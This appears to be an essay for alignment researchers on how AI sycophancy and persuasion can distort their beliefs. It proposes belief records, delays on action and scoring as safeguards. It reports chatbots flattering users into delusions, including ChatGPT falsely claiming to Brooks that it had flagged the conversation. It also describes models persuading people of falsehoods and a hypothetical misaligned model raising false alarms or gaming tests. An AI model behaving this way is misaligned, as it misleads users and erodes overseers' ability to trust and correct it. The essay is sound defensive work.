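The chatbot isn't trying to lead the user to either answer. The experiment measured how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, using 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. That chatbot's reports no longer carried any information about the truth, so the user's first opinion determined the outcome. Even when the chatbot was sycophantic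 in only 10% of rounds, users became this sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial one.

Requiring the chatbot to report only true evidence made spirals rarer but didn't eliminate them. The reason follows from the paper's settings. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false answer 40% of the time, whatever the user says. A truthful sycophant can choose between two pieces of evidence, and at least one favours the false answer 64% of the time, so a user who states the false answer will hear true evidence for it that often. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, further conversation will on average make a user who is more than about 71% sure of the false answer even surer.

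The authors also tried warning the user, who then understood the chatbot's strategy and had to infer only how often it was sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was obvious enough for the user to discount. The informed user did worse against the truthful sycophant than against the one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like honest reporting.

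The title is accurate, but the alarming rates are for users who wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. If a user's assumptions are right and they start from even odds, probability theory implies that they will reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The simulated users also get all their evidence from the chatbot. Suspicion alone doesn't break this loop, but a researcher can break it by running an experiment whose result doesn't depend on anything they have told the assistant.

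### Agreeable advice that still informs

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the gloomier predictions. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investment choices, tax calculations and economic games. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, participants with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this.

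Instead, the two sides moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but it still didn't push people further apart than if they had decided alone. People also found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version, so there seems to be a limit to how much agreement users want. The paper attributes these results to people learning something from the chatbot's facts and making some allowance for its flattery.

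These results probably differ from those of the number task because the two involve different kinds of question. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work and correct someone's arithmetic even while flattering them. In the number task, it could help only by showing sequences that might prove the participant wrong. A researcher checking a statistical method is more like Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. One trying to work out why a new model behaves strangely is closer to the number task, because the assistant has no stored answer and mostly works with the hypothesis the researcher supplies.

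Confidence went up in this experiment too. The ordinary chatbot made people more confident both on questions with a correct answer and on questions without one, and it improved their accuracy on the first kind by 0.12 standard deviations. Higher confidence after a conversation with an AI may therefore be partly deserved, but people cannot tell how much of it is deserved just from how confident they feel.

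### The Brooks case

In May 2025, a Canadian named Allan Brooks spent three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later obtained the whole transcript. It is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

Brooks was 47 and had no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe his case alongside several others, and write that he began by discussing thought experiments. The chatbot encouraged an idea for a formula, and the idea grew until he believed that it put the world's technological infrastructure in danger. He asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that it was, including when he asked whether the chatbot was just hyping him up. Because the system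 would have given these assurances anyway, all fifty were no better evidence than one, which was itself very weak evidence.

Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling. According to Fortune (2025), Adler's analysis also found that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free.

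The case shows a possible sequence in which a chatbot encourages an idea and the user relies on the same chatbot for every check on it. It can't show how often this happens, or whether it would have happened to Brooks with a less agreeable chatbot. Larger collections of chat logs help a little with the second question. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model in which chatbot and user influenced each other fitted the logs of delusional conversations better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But those logs come from conversations that had already gone wrong. On frequency, Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure would include people who were already ill, and it would miss a sane researcher who had become too sure of a result.

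The models have also changed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants who audited chatbots' replies to delusional users noted that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions, while the newer GPT-5 more often calmed things down, though not always.

Brooks's lack of mathematical training may not fully explain the episode. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, reports that Adler began to doubt his own expertise while reading the transcript. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a patient who had worked on language models. Two anecdotes don't show how often this happens to experts, but they suggest that knowing how these systems work is not a complete defence.

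### Questioning an agreeable system

A few habits should make agreement less misleading. Most of the evidence for them concerns how models answer, and there is much less evidence on whether people who adopt the habits end up with sounder beliefs.

The simplest precaution is to record a confidence level as well as a position before contact with the system. In the number task, a note saying only "I think the rule is going up by 2" would have read the same before and after, even though the participant's confidence rose. A figure also lets the researcher check whether the evidence justifies the change. A rise from 70% to 90% would be justified if the conversation turned up evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. If the researcher can point only to a good discussion, the original figure was probably more accurate. This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of these experiments tested whether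 recording confidence keeps it from rising.

Researchers can also leave their hypothesis out of their questions. Instead of asking whether the assistant agrees that a model failed a test on purpose, they can ask what might explain the scores. The evidence for this approach is better. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and still more when users wrote in the first person. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. In Parikh's tests, stating a preference raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of 106 models.

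Leaving an opinion out of a question is safer than stating it tentatively, since nobody can easily predict which phrasing a given model will defer to. Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy rose with the user's stated certainty, but Parikh found nearly the reverse for short tags at the end of a sentence. When the question named only one option, models agreed with "maybe?" 27 points more often than with "right?". Newer models especially tended to resist "right?", yet they still went along with a plainly stated preference.

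A researcher who withholds a hypothesis from an assistant can't ask the assistant to criticise it. A reasonable compromise is to ask an open question first, save the answer, and only then present the hypothesis as someone else's and ask for its weaknesses. The assistant can still infer the hypothesis before then from the files the researcher uploads or the results they choose to mention.

Asking in both directions mainly tests how much the assistant's agreement is worth. In one session the researcher suggests that the model failed on purpose, and in another that it simply couldn't do the task. If the assistant agrees both times, its agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the researcher should ignore it. *When the market asks no price* cites a benchmark in which models sided with both parties to a moral conflict in 48% of cases, depending on who was asking. A related technique works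 within a single answer. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite, which cut sycophancy to near zero without making the models ignore real evidence. Instructing them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. Neither technique guards against a system that deliberately argues one side badly, like the hypothetical politician's adviser.

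Some evidence also supports starting a fresh session, though it varies by model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students and tested how five models gave personal advice with and without that history. The largest increases in agreement generally came from memory profiles, the summaries of a user that some chatbots carry from one conversation to the next. These raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Opening a new window with the memory feature still on may therefore leave much of the problem in place. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites tests in which models that had once given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns, which is a reason to start again after an argument.

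Starting a fresh session clears the model's record of the conversation, but the researcher still remembers it. Someone who has spent an hour developing a theory with an assistant will probably ask the new session the questions that theory suggests. If the new session runs on the same model, its agreement is not independent confirmation.

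## Deciding what to fix in advance: beliefs, actions or procedures

Careful questioning should make misleading conversations rarer, but it won't prevent them all. So researchers can also decide, before talking to the system, how they will treat any change of mind that follows. The simplest rule would be to keep their present view whatever the system says. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule can ever be rational.

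### When to trust a future opinion

People usually have good reason to trust their future opinions, because they will have more evidence by then. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle called Reflection, which he first proposed in 1984. As Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, it says roughly that a person's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have later. In symbols, where P is someone's probability now and pₜ is their probability at a later time t:

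P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

Supposing they will be 80% sure of a claim tomorrow, a person should be 80% sure of it today. Their confidence today should therefore be the average of the levels they might reach tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If they think they are equally likely to end up at 10% or 50%, they should be at 30% now.

In van Fraassen's example, a weather forecaster announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, then updates the figure in the morning. If the forecaster's own rules guarantee a morning figure below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight, the evening forecast is already defective and the forecaster should revise the rules.

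Researchers can test their own expectations before they interview a model. If they expect the interview to leave them more convinced that the model is harmless, and they trust the evidence they expect to hear, they should already be more convinced. If they don't trust that evidence, they are predicting that the interview will mislead them.

The philosopher David Christensen's counterexample to Reflection is a drug that makes anyone who takes it almost certain that they can fly. A person about to take it knows how confident they will soon be, but it would be absurd to share that confidence now. Maher gives an everyday version, in which people rightly discount in advance the opinions they will form while drunk.

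Van Fraassen replies that if the drug leaves people unable to manage their beliefs, what they say under its influence isn't really their opinion, so Reflection doesn't apply. If they will still be in control, he says, they should commit themselves now to changing their minds only for good reasons. He mentions people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains. When the chilblains get worse, these people wait for a stronger pain than before instead of forecasting rain every day.

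A researcher whom a model has persuaded will feel perfectly lucid, so they will probably regard the new opinion as their own. The chilblain example fits them better than the drug example does. They can treat the feeling of being convinced as a reading from an instrument that has become oversensitive, and demand more before they act on it.

### The dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture, Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to justify a much stronger precaution. Gilbert Harman published it the following year.

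1. A person knows some claim, p.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
3. The person can work this out, so they know that any evidence against p is misleading.
4. Above all, they want to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. They should therefore resolve now not to let any future evidence against p influence them.

A researcher who knows that a model sabotaged an experiment could apparently use this argument to dismiss the model's defence before hearing it.

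Harman replied that new evidence can make someone lose knowledge they had. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, illustrates this with someone who is 96% sure of p, where knowing p requires being at least 95% sure. Strong counterevidence lowers their confidence below 95%, so they no longer know p. They therefore no longer know that the counterevidence is misleading, and can't dismiss it on that ground.

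Kripke pointed out that this doesn't deal with a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. Beddor answers with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make them ill for a day. By the afternoon they will either have the money or not, so they will have no reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this can't rationally intend to drink. Beddor argues that people likewise can't rationally intend to disregard evidence if they know that disregarding it will be irrational when it arrives.

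It is harder to show that avoiding the evidence altogether is a mistake. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, and raises it if the evidence might change what the person does. But the proof assumes that people will respond correctly to the evidence. Beddor accepts that someone who knows they give too much weight to anything on BuzzFeed can reasonably avoid reading it. A researcher who expects a model's arguments to move them too far is in a similar position, but may have to read those arguments for work.

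How the evidence reached the researcher also matters. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, considers a football fan who reads in one newspaper that Arsenal won and then sees a different result in another. If someone picked out the second newspaper because it disagreed with the first, the fan can reasonably keep believing that Arsenal won, since newspapers picked that way will usually be wrong. An argument from a system that would have argued against the researcher's view in any case deserves similar treatment.

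*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) accepts the paradoxical conclusion that people lose nothing by ignoring evidence against a true belief if its truth is all they care about. An airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous has no need to screen him. The paper grants that dogmatism is a poor general strategy, because many of our beliefs are false. That concession matters more to researchers than the main conclusion, because they have to choose their rules without knowing which of their beliefs are false.

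### How much being persuaded is worth

Instead of ignoring counterarguments or accepting every convincing one, researchers can treat the fact that they were persuaded as a piece of evidence and ask how strong it is. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(persuaded | true) / P(persuaded | false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

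Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that a model has experiences that matter morally. The odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. If the persuader would succeed 90% of the time when right and 80% when wrong, the researcher should multiply the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, after hearing a convincing argument. The odds rise to 0.48, a probability of about 0.33. If the persuader would succeed 90% of the time when right and 20% when wrong, the multiplier is 4.5 and the probability rises to about 0.66. The argument is convincing in both cases, and the researcher may not be able to tell from the conversation which kind of persuader they are dealing with.

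This calculation satisfies Reflection. The persuader with the 90% and 80% success rates would convince the researcher 83% of the time overall, after which their confidence should be about 0.33. The other 17% of the time it would fail, and their confidence should drop to about 0.18, because the failure is evidence against the claim. The weighted average is 0.30, where they started. If the researcher instead jumped to 0.90 whenever the persuader convinced them and stayed at 0.30 otherwise, their expected future confidence would be about 0.80, and they could tell before the conversation began that this was too high.

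The best available success rates for the formula are discouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. They told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, on the questions the students were least sure about, the model talked them out of their answers 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. The difference could be due to chance, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.

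Whether the model was right made more difference to its success when it challenged answers that students had given confidently. In the students' first conversations, across two experiments, it succeeded 84% of the time when right and 57% when wrong. That ratio of about 1.5 would take the researcher in the example from a probability of 0.30 to 0.39. Jones and colleagues suggest that students caught more falsehoods where they already knew something about the subject, which would make being persuaded least informative on the questions where a researcher most needs help.

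*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against it. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, yet people rated the arguments for them as slightly stronger than the arguments against.

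In both studies, the researchers chose which side the AI would take. An ordinary assistant usually chooses its own side, and that choice may carry information. Suppose an assistant argues for a claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and convinces the researcher in 80% of those conversations either way. It will then convince the researcher of the claim 72% of the time if the claim is true and 24% of the time if it is false. That outcome is three times as likely if the claim is true, so a researcher who gave the claim a probability of 0.30 should raise it to 0.56. But all of that information comes from which side the assistant took. A one-word answer would have been just as informative, so the researcher should give no extra weight to eloquence. If the assistant flatters its users, or has been trained to give a fixed answer about its own nature, even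 its choice of side carries very little information.

### Checking the argument separately

A researcher who finds an argument persuasive has some evidence that its conclusion is true, but the argument itself may contain better evidence. If a model's explanation for its poor results is a corrupted data file, the researcher can open the file. A corrupted file would support the explanation even if the model were very unreliable. The researcher should then judge the explanation by what they found in the file and give little extra weight to how convincing the model was, because the file was part of what made it convincing.

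Checking a few claims can also help show whether a conversation was misleading. Costello and colleagues used an automated fact-checker on the models' claims. When the standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, 23% of its checkable claims were plainly false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against them. If false claims were spread evenly, checking five at random would find at least one false claim in about 73% of the misleading conversations and 21% of the others. Finding one would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of the conversation being misleading.

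This test is much weaker against a system that misleads by selecting true facts. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims fell to 6% when it argued for the conspiracy theories and 4% when it argued against them, a difference too small for a spot check to detect. The model still raised belief in the theories, though by only 4.6 points. A system can also steer the researcher towards checks that it will pass. The researcher is therefore safer working out what else should be true if the explanation is right, and checking something the system didn't mention.

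Some arguments contain little that anyone can check. For example, whether a model's reports of its experiences give it moral status depends partly on philosophical premises, which nobody can settle by reading log files.

### The case for ignoring a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends refusing to be convinced on subjects like these. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. Later he read other fringe authors, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. Some of them had to be wrong, so he realized that feeling convinced wasn't a reliable sign of truth in that field. In terms of the formula,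 his likelihood ratio was 1, so he was right to keep his prior.

Alexander applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Alignment researchers know their field, but many of its questions are still open. Asking a system the same question framed in opposite directions can expose sycophancy, and it also works as a version of his test. If the system argues compellingly for two incompatible positions, neither argument should change the researcher's view much.

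Even an honest, well-meaning system might lead its users to a wrong answer that they find irresistible. Suppose its developers want it to be good at philosophy and have professional philosophers grade its arguments. It will learn to write arguments that convince philosophers, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether those arguments are also correct. The developers could penalise it whenever it convinces a grader of something they can prove false, but there are few such proofs in moral philosophy.

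### What refusing to listen costs

One objection is that a researcher who ignores good arguments will never correct their mistakes. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility. Alexander concedes that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. The objection is serious in alignment research, a young field where some widely shared assumptions are probably mistaken.

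In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model talked participants into a conspiracy theory, and a second conversation then corrected its false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A researcher who decided after a similar first conversation to hear no more on the subject could be left with the false belief.

The size of the loss depends on the persuader. The table below compares three policies for the researcher who starts at 0.30. Each policy's score is the expected squared gap between the researcher's final confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.50 would score 0.25.

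| Policy | Persuader succeeds 90% when right, 80% when wrong | Persuader succeeds 90% when right, 20% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.30 whatever happens | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Go to 0.90 if persuaded, otherwise stay at 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Revise by the formula | 0.21 | 0.12 |

If the persuader is almost as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right, a researcher who refuses to listen loses almost nothing, while one who believes whatever sounds convincing does very badly. If the persuader rarely convinces people when it is wrong, even the credulous researcher does better than the one who refuses to listen. Revising beliefs by the formula is never worse than either approach, but the researcher must know roughly how reliable the persuader is and stay calm enough to use that knowledge.

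Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people won't learn from experience alone whether to trust an AI. In one experiment, the AI tried to talk students out of correct answers that they had given with 95% confidence on average. Among students who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded 38% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers rarely get quick feedback on claims about a model's motives, so they may go on trusting a system that has misled them several times.

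### Three things to bind

A researcher who wants to bind their future self can fix a belief in advance, limit how they will act on a new belief, or fix the procedure they will use to revise their beliefs.

| What is fixed | A possible rule | If the system's argument is bad | If the argument is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief | "I will stay at 30%, whatever the model says" | The researcher keeps a sound view | The researcher stays wrong and doesn't find out |
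| The action | "I will not widen the model's access within two weeks of an interview" | The researcher may be wrong, but colleagues have time to notice | The right decision comes two weeks late |
| The procedure | "I will not go above 40% without a check that I chose and that doesn't rely on the model" | The claim will often fail the check | The researcher changes their mind, at the price of a check |

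Of the three, a commitment to a belief is the hardest to justify, because it requires the researcher to disregard evidence even when doing so is irrational. It may also be impossible to keep, since people can't just decide to remain unconvinced. A researcher who tried might hide a new opinion that colleagues ought to know about.

Limits on action avoid both problems. A researcher can be convinced that a model deserves wider access, say so openly, and still leave its access unchanged for two weeks. Most of the damage from a false belief comes from acting on it, so a delay gives considerable protection even if it doesn't correct the belief.

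But the toxin puzzle still partly applies, because once persuaded, the researcher may regard the delay as a mistake, and people easily talk themselves out of rules that look like mistakes. The rule will be easier to keep if waiting does little harm, since a two-week delay can then be sensible even for someone who is 95% sure. The researcher can also give a colleague control of the access settings, much as Ulysses relied on his crew. Beddor's argument against irrational intentions doesn't rule this out, because he treats taking steps to make one's future self do something as importantly different from merely intending to do it.

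Fixing the procedure comes closest to what van Fraassen recommends, since it commits people to how they will change their minds without committing them to a conclusion. In Alexander's example from medicine, responsible doctors ignore most exciting new studies, because so many turn out to be wrong, and change their practice only after other researchers have repeated and reviewed the work. A researcher can adopt a similar standard before contact and note in the belief record what sort of evidence would meet it.

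### How well the cheaper rules hold up

The argument for fixing actions and procedures in advance is strongest when a claim is testable and the decision can wait. Nobody has run an experiment comparing rules that fix beliefs, actions or procedures, and whether people keep written commitments at all is a separate empirical question. The less demanding rules could also fail in at least four ways.

Limits on action cover only the actions someone thought to list. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, a rule covering only the final recommendation would have applied too late, because the agent had already influenced the choices behind it. A researcher who has promised not to widen a model's access may still drop an awkward experiment or write a gentler summary without breaking that promise. The rules therefore need to cover early analytical choices as well as major decisions such as widening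 access.

A two-week delay is too long if a model persuades a researcher that a test is about to cause harm and the model is right. An exemption for such cases would be better limited to steps that are easy to undo, whether they raise or reduce risk. If it instead covered steps that reduce risk, such as pausing the test, a misaligned system could exploit it, for instance by raising false alarms about a rival model or a careful colleague.

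A vague procedure is unlikely to help much. Jones and colleagues told students that their AI adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but it still persuaded most of them on the questions they were unsure about. A rule such as "I will look for independent evidence" is not much more specific than that. A persuaded researcher can easily count a result that supports their new view as independent evidence, so the rule should specify the check, or at least who will judge whether a check is good enough.

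Philosophical claims are the most difficult because there may be no check to name in advance. The researcher who is 30% sure that a model has experiences that matter morally can consult colleagues, but the same argument may persuade them for the same bad reasons. In practice, the procedure may amount to staying near 30% for now. This is much like fixing the belief, but it is still useful that the researcher has said what would reopen the question, such as a new way of testing models' reports about themselves. Meanwhile, the researcher has to rely mainly on limits on action. Those limits have a drawback here too, since the model may be suffering while the researcher waits.

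A capable system could also argue against the rules, and it might be right, because people sometimes write bad rules. Researchers should be able to change them, but not while they are in contact with the system. They could first require a week away from it and the agreement of a colleague who has heard the reasons for the change. It isn't clear that a week is long enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had mostly faded when they checked several months later, but they didn't check sooner.

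## Writing predictions before contact

A researcher who has resolved not to go above 40% without an independent check needs the belief record, weeks later, to see what they resolved and how sure they were at the time. Experiments on memory suggest that many people wouldn't remember this, even though they would expect to.

### Why memory can't replace the record

Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). Some time after the trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% after two weeks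 and 84% after three to six months.

The errors could be large. On the trend line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance, and later thought it had happened, would remember saying about 61%. Errors in the other direction, for events that students thought hadn't happened, were weaker and could have been due to chance. Students who had forgotten a figure were instructed to give the one they would have chosen at the time, so some were probably reconstructing their answers, but a researcher without a record would have to do the same.

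Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The forum essay *Hindsight bias* quotes Fischhoff's argument that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them give their own theories very weak tests.

The students could learn how Nixon's trips turned out, but a persuaded researcher may have learned only an argument. Wolfe and Williams (2018) studied a situation closer to the researcher's in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. They asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of the students read a one-sided text on the research, reported their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.

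Students who read a text that contradicted their view started at an average of 2.23 on a nine-point scale, where 1 was the firmest version of that view. After reading, they averaged 4.02 but recalled having started at 3.58. They had moved 1.79 points but remembered moving only 0.44, about a quarter as far. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result. How well students remembered the text was not clearly related to how well they remembered their earlier belief, so careful reading may not help people remember what they used to believe.

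Part of the error was ordinary forgetting, because students whose text supported their view also underestimated how sure they had been, though by less. The students also had little invested in the question. A researcher will probably remember a view they have defended in print, but is less likely to remember whether they were 60% or 75% sure of it.

The same thing can happen after a conversation. Wolfe and Williams describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students discussed bussing pupils to integrate schools. Each group agreed on the issue, except for one member who secretly worked with the experimenters and argued strongly for the other side. The students shifted towards that person's position, then remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to the ones they had first reported.

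### What to write down

Suppose a model has failed an alignment test and a researcher is about to ask it why. The researcher expects it to blame the test. Some tests are defective, but a capable model could probably describe a plausible defect in almost any test. Before the conversation, the researcher might write the following record.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "A defect in the test caused this failure. A colleague who has not read the model's explanation will settle this by auditing the test's code and grading." |
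| Probability | "0.25" |
| Reasons | "We have investigated 12 earlier failures, and 3 came from faulty tests. Nothing about this one looks unusual." |
| Evidence that would change it | "The model's argument, if it convinces me: likelihood ratio 1.2 for the whole conversation. An independent rerun that the model passes: 4. A rerun that it fails: 1/4." |
| Actions that depend on it | "The failure stays in our safety report unless the audit finds a defect. If I reach 0.60, I will ask for the audit to start early." |
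| Review date | "Four weeks from today, with a named colleague." |

Someone other than the researcher must be able to settle the claim. If the claim is only "The test was unfair," the researcher can decide later what counts as unfair, and a model could help them decide. Naming the auditor and the method in advance removes most of that freedom. Some claims can't be settled by the review date, such as whether a model has experiences. For these, the researcher can record predictions about related evidence, such as whether the model's reports about itself will stay the same when a colleague rewords the questions.

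The reasons begin with a base rate, which is how often similar claims have turned out to be true, so that the probability doesn't depend entirely on the researcher's mood. Three cases out of 12 is a small sample, so 0.15 or 0.35 would also have been reasonable. The exact figure matters less than having one that the researcher can't revise later.

The reasons also help at the review. If the researcher ends up at 0.80 but can't say which of the original reasons has failed, that is a sign of drift.

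### From 0.25 to 0.62

The ratio of 1.2 for the model's argument comes from two guesses. The researcher expects to find the argument convincing 90% of the time if the test is defective and 75% of the time if it isn't, and 0.90/0.75 is 1.2. This ratio is between the ratios of about 1 and 1.5 from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which GPT-4.5 tried to change students' answers.

A probability of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, or about 0.33. The update then has two steps:

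- After a convincing argument, the odds are 0.33 × 1.2 = 0.40, which is a probability of about 0.29.
- After a rerun that the model also passes, the odds are 0.40 × 4 = 1.60, which is a probability of about 0.62.

If the model fails the rerun instead, the odds drop to 0.10 and the probability to about 0.09. An unconvincing argument should also count against the claim. By the same two guesses, the argument would be unconvincing 10% of the time if the test were defective and 25% of the time if it weren't, so the researcher's probability would fall from 0.25 to about 0.12.

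The entry gives one ratio for the whole conversation because the model may offer many arguments. If the researcher multiplied by 1.2 for each of ten arguments, they would reach 0.67 even if no one had checked anything. The extra arguments would add very little evidence, as with ChatGPT's fifty assurances to Brooks.

For the rerun, a colleague writes new questions and a new grading program from the test's original specification, without reusing the old code or reading the model's explanation. The ratio of 4 comes from assuming that the model would pass this version 80% of the time if the old test was defective and 20% of the time if the failure was genuine. The 20% can't be zero, because a misaligned model may sometimes behave well. Owain Evans, who studies how training can make models misaligned, told 80,000 Hours in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal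 learning* that the same model may give a misaligned answer to a question once and an aligned answer the next time. The model might also behave better because it recognises the rerun as a test. Running the new test many times would help with the inconsistent answers, but not with a model that recognises the test.

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the rerun doesn't depend on the conversation. If the model influenced the design of the rerun, the ratio for a pass is much lower than 4.

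The model may also point to something the researcher didn't anticipate, such as a line of the grading program that marks every refusal as a failure. Since the record contains no ratio for this evidence, the researcher can agree on one with a colleague before looking at the code. Afterwards, they could easily pick a ratio to justify the conclusion they had already reached.

### Scoring the prediction

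Once the auditor has settled the claim, the researcher can score their confidence with the Brier score, the squared-gap measure from the earlier comparison of policies for responding to a persuader. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, give the formula for N predictions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The possible scores for the claim about the test are as follows.

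| Stated confidence in a defect | Score if the test was defective | Score if the test was sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, before contact | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.29, after the argument | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.62, after the argument and a passed rerun | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.90, if the argument alone had won the researcher over | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Lower Brier scores are better, and researchers can expect the lowest score by writing the probability they actually believe. A researcher who thinks the probability is 0.25 can expect to score about 0.19 by writing 0.25, but 0.25 by writing 0 to sound decisive or 0.50 to sound cautious.

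A single score is weak evidence of good judgment, because a credulous researcher who jumps to 0.90 will get an excellent score whenever the model happens to be right. Scores become more informative over a few dozen claims, especially if the researcher scores both the sealed probability and the one they held after contact. If the later probabilities score worse on average, the conversations are probably making the researcher's judgment worse.

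Always answering 0.50 gives a score of 0.25, which may be too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues tried to predict whether extra training on a given dataset would make a model misbehave in a given way. This happened in only about 22% of their test cases, so answering 0.22 every time would have scored about 0.17. The best forecasting method in the paper scored 0.134. Researchers should likewise compare their scores with the score they would have got by always answering with the base rate.

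Asking an AI system for the probability is an unreliable shortcut. When Chen and colleagues asked leading models for forecasts, the models did about as well as chance. On a set of cases where half the outcomes were positive, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Models asked to forecast how training would affect them did worse than chance. A method that did better used an AI agent to examine the dataset and a separate statistical model to combine the agent's ratings with past results.

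### Sealing the record

A record is useful only if the researcher can't quietly edit it. A file's date isn't enough, since anyone can change a computer's clock. A timestamp is more convincing if it comes from a system the researcher doesn't control, such as a colleague's email account or a public registry for research plans.

For most teams, the simplest option is for the researcher to send the record to a colleague, who keeps the copy and brings it to the review. The colleague can also point out beforehand that the claim is too vague, which an automatic timestamp can't do. But the colleague then knows the researcher's view, which could affect their own judgment, so someone else should audit the test.

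Sometimes the record contains things a team can't share, such as the name of an unreleased model. The researcher can commit to the contents without revealing them by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used version, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The researcher publishes the hash before contact and reveals the file afterwards. Anyone can then run the program on the file and check that the hashes match.

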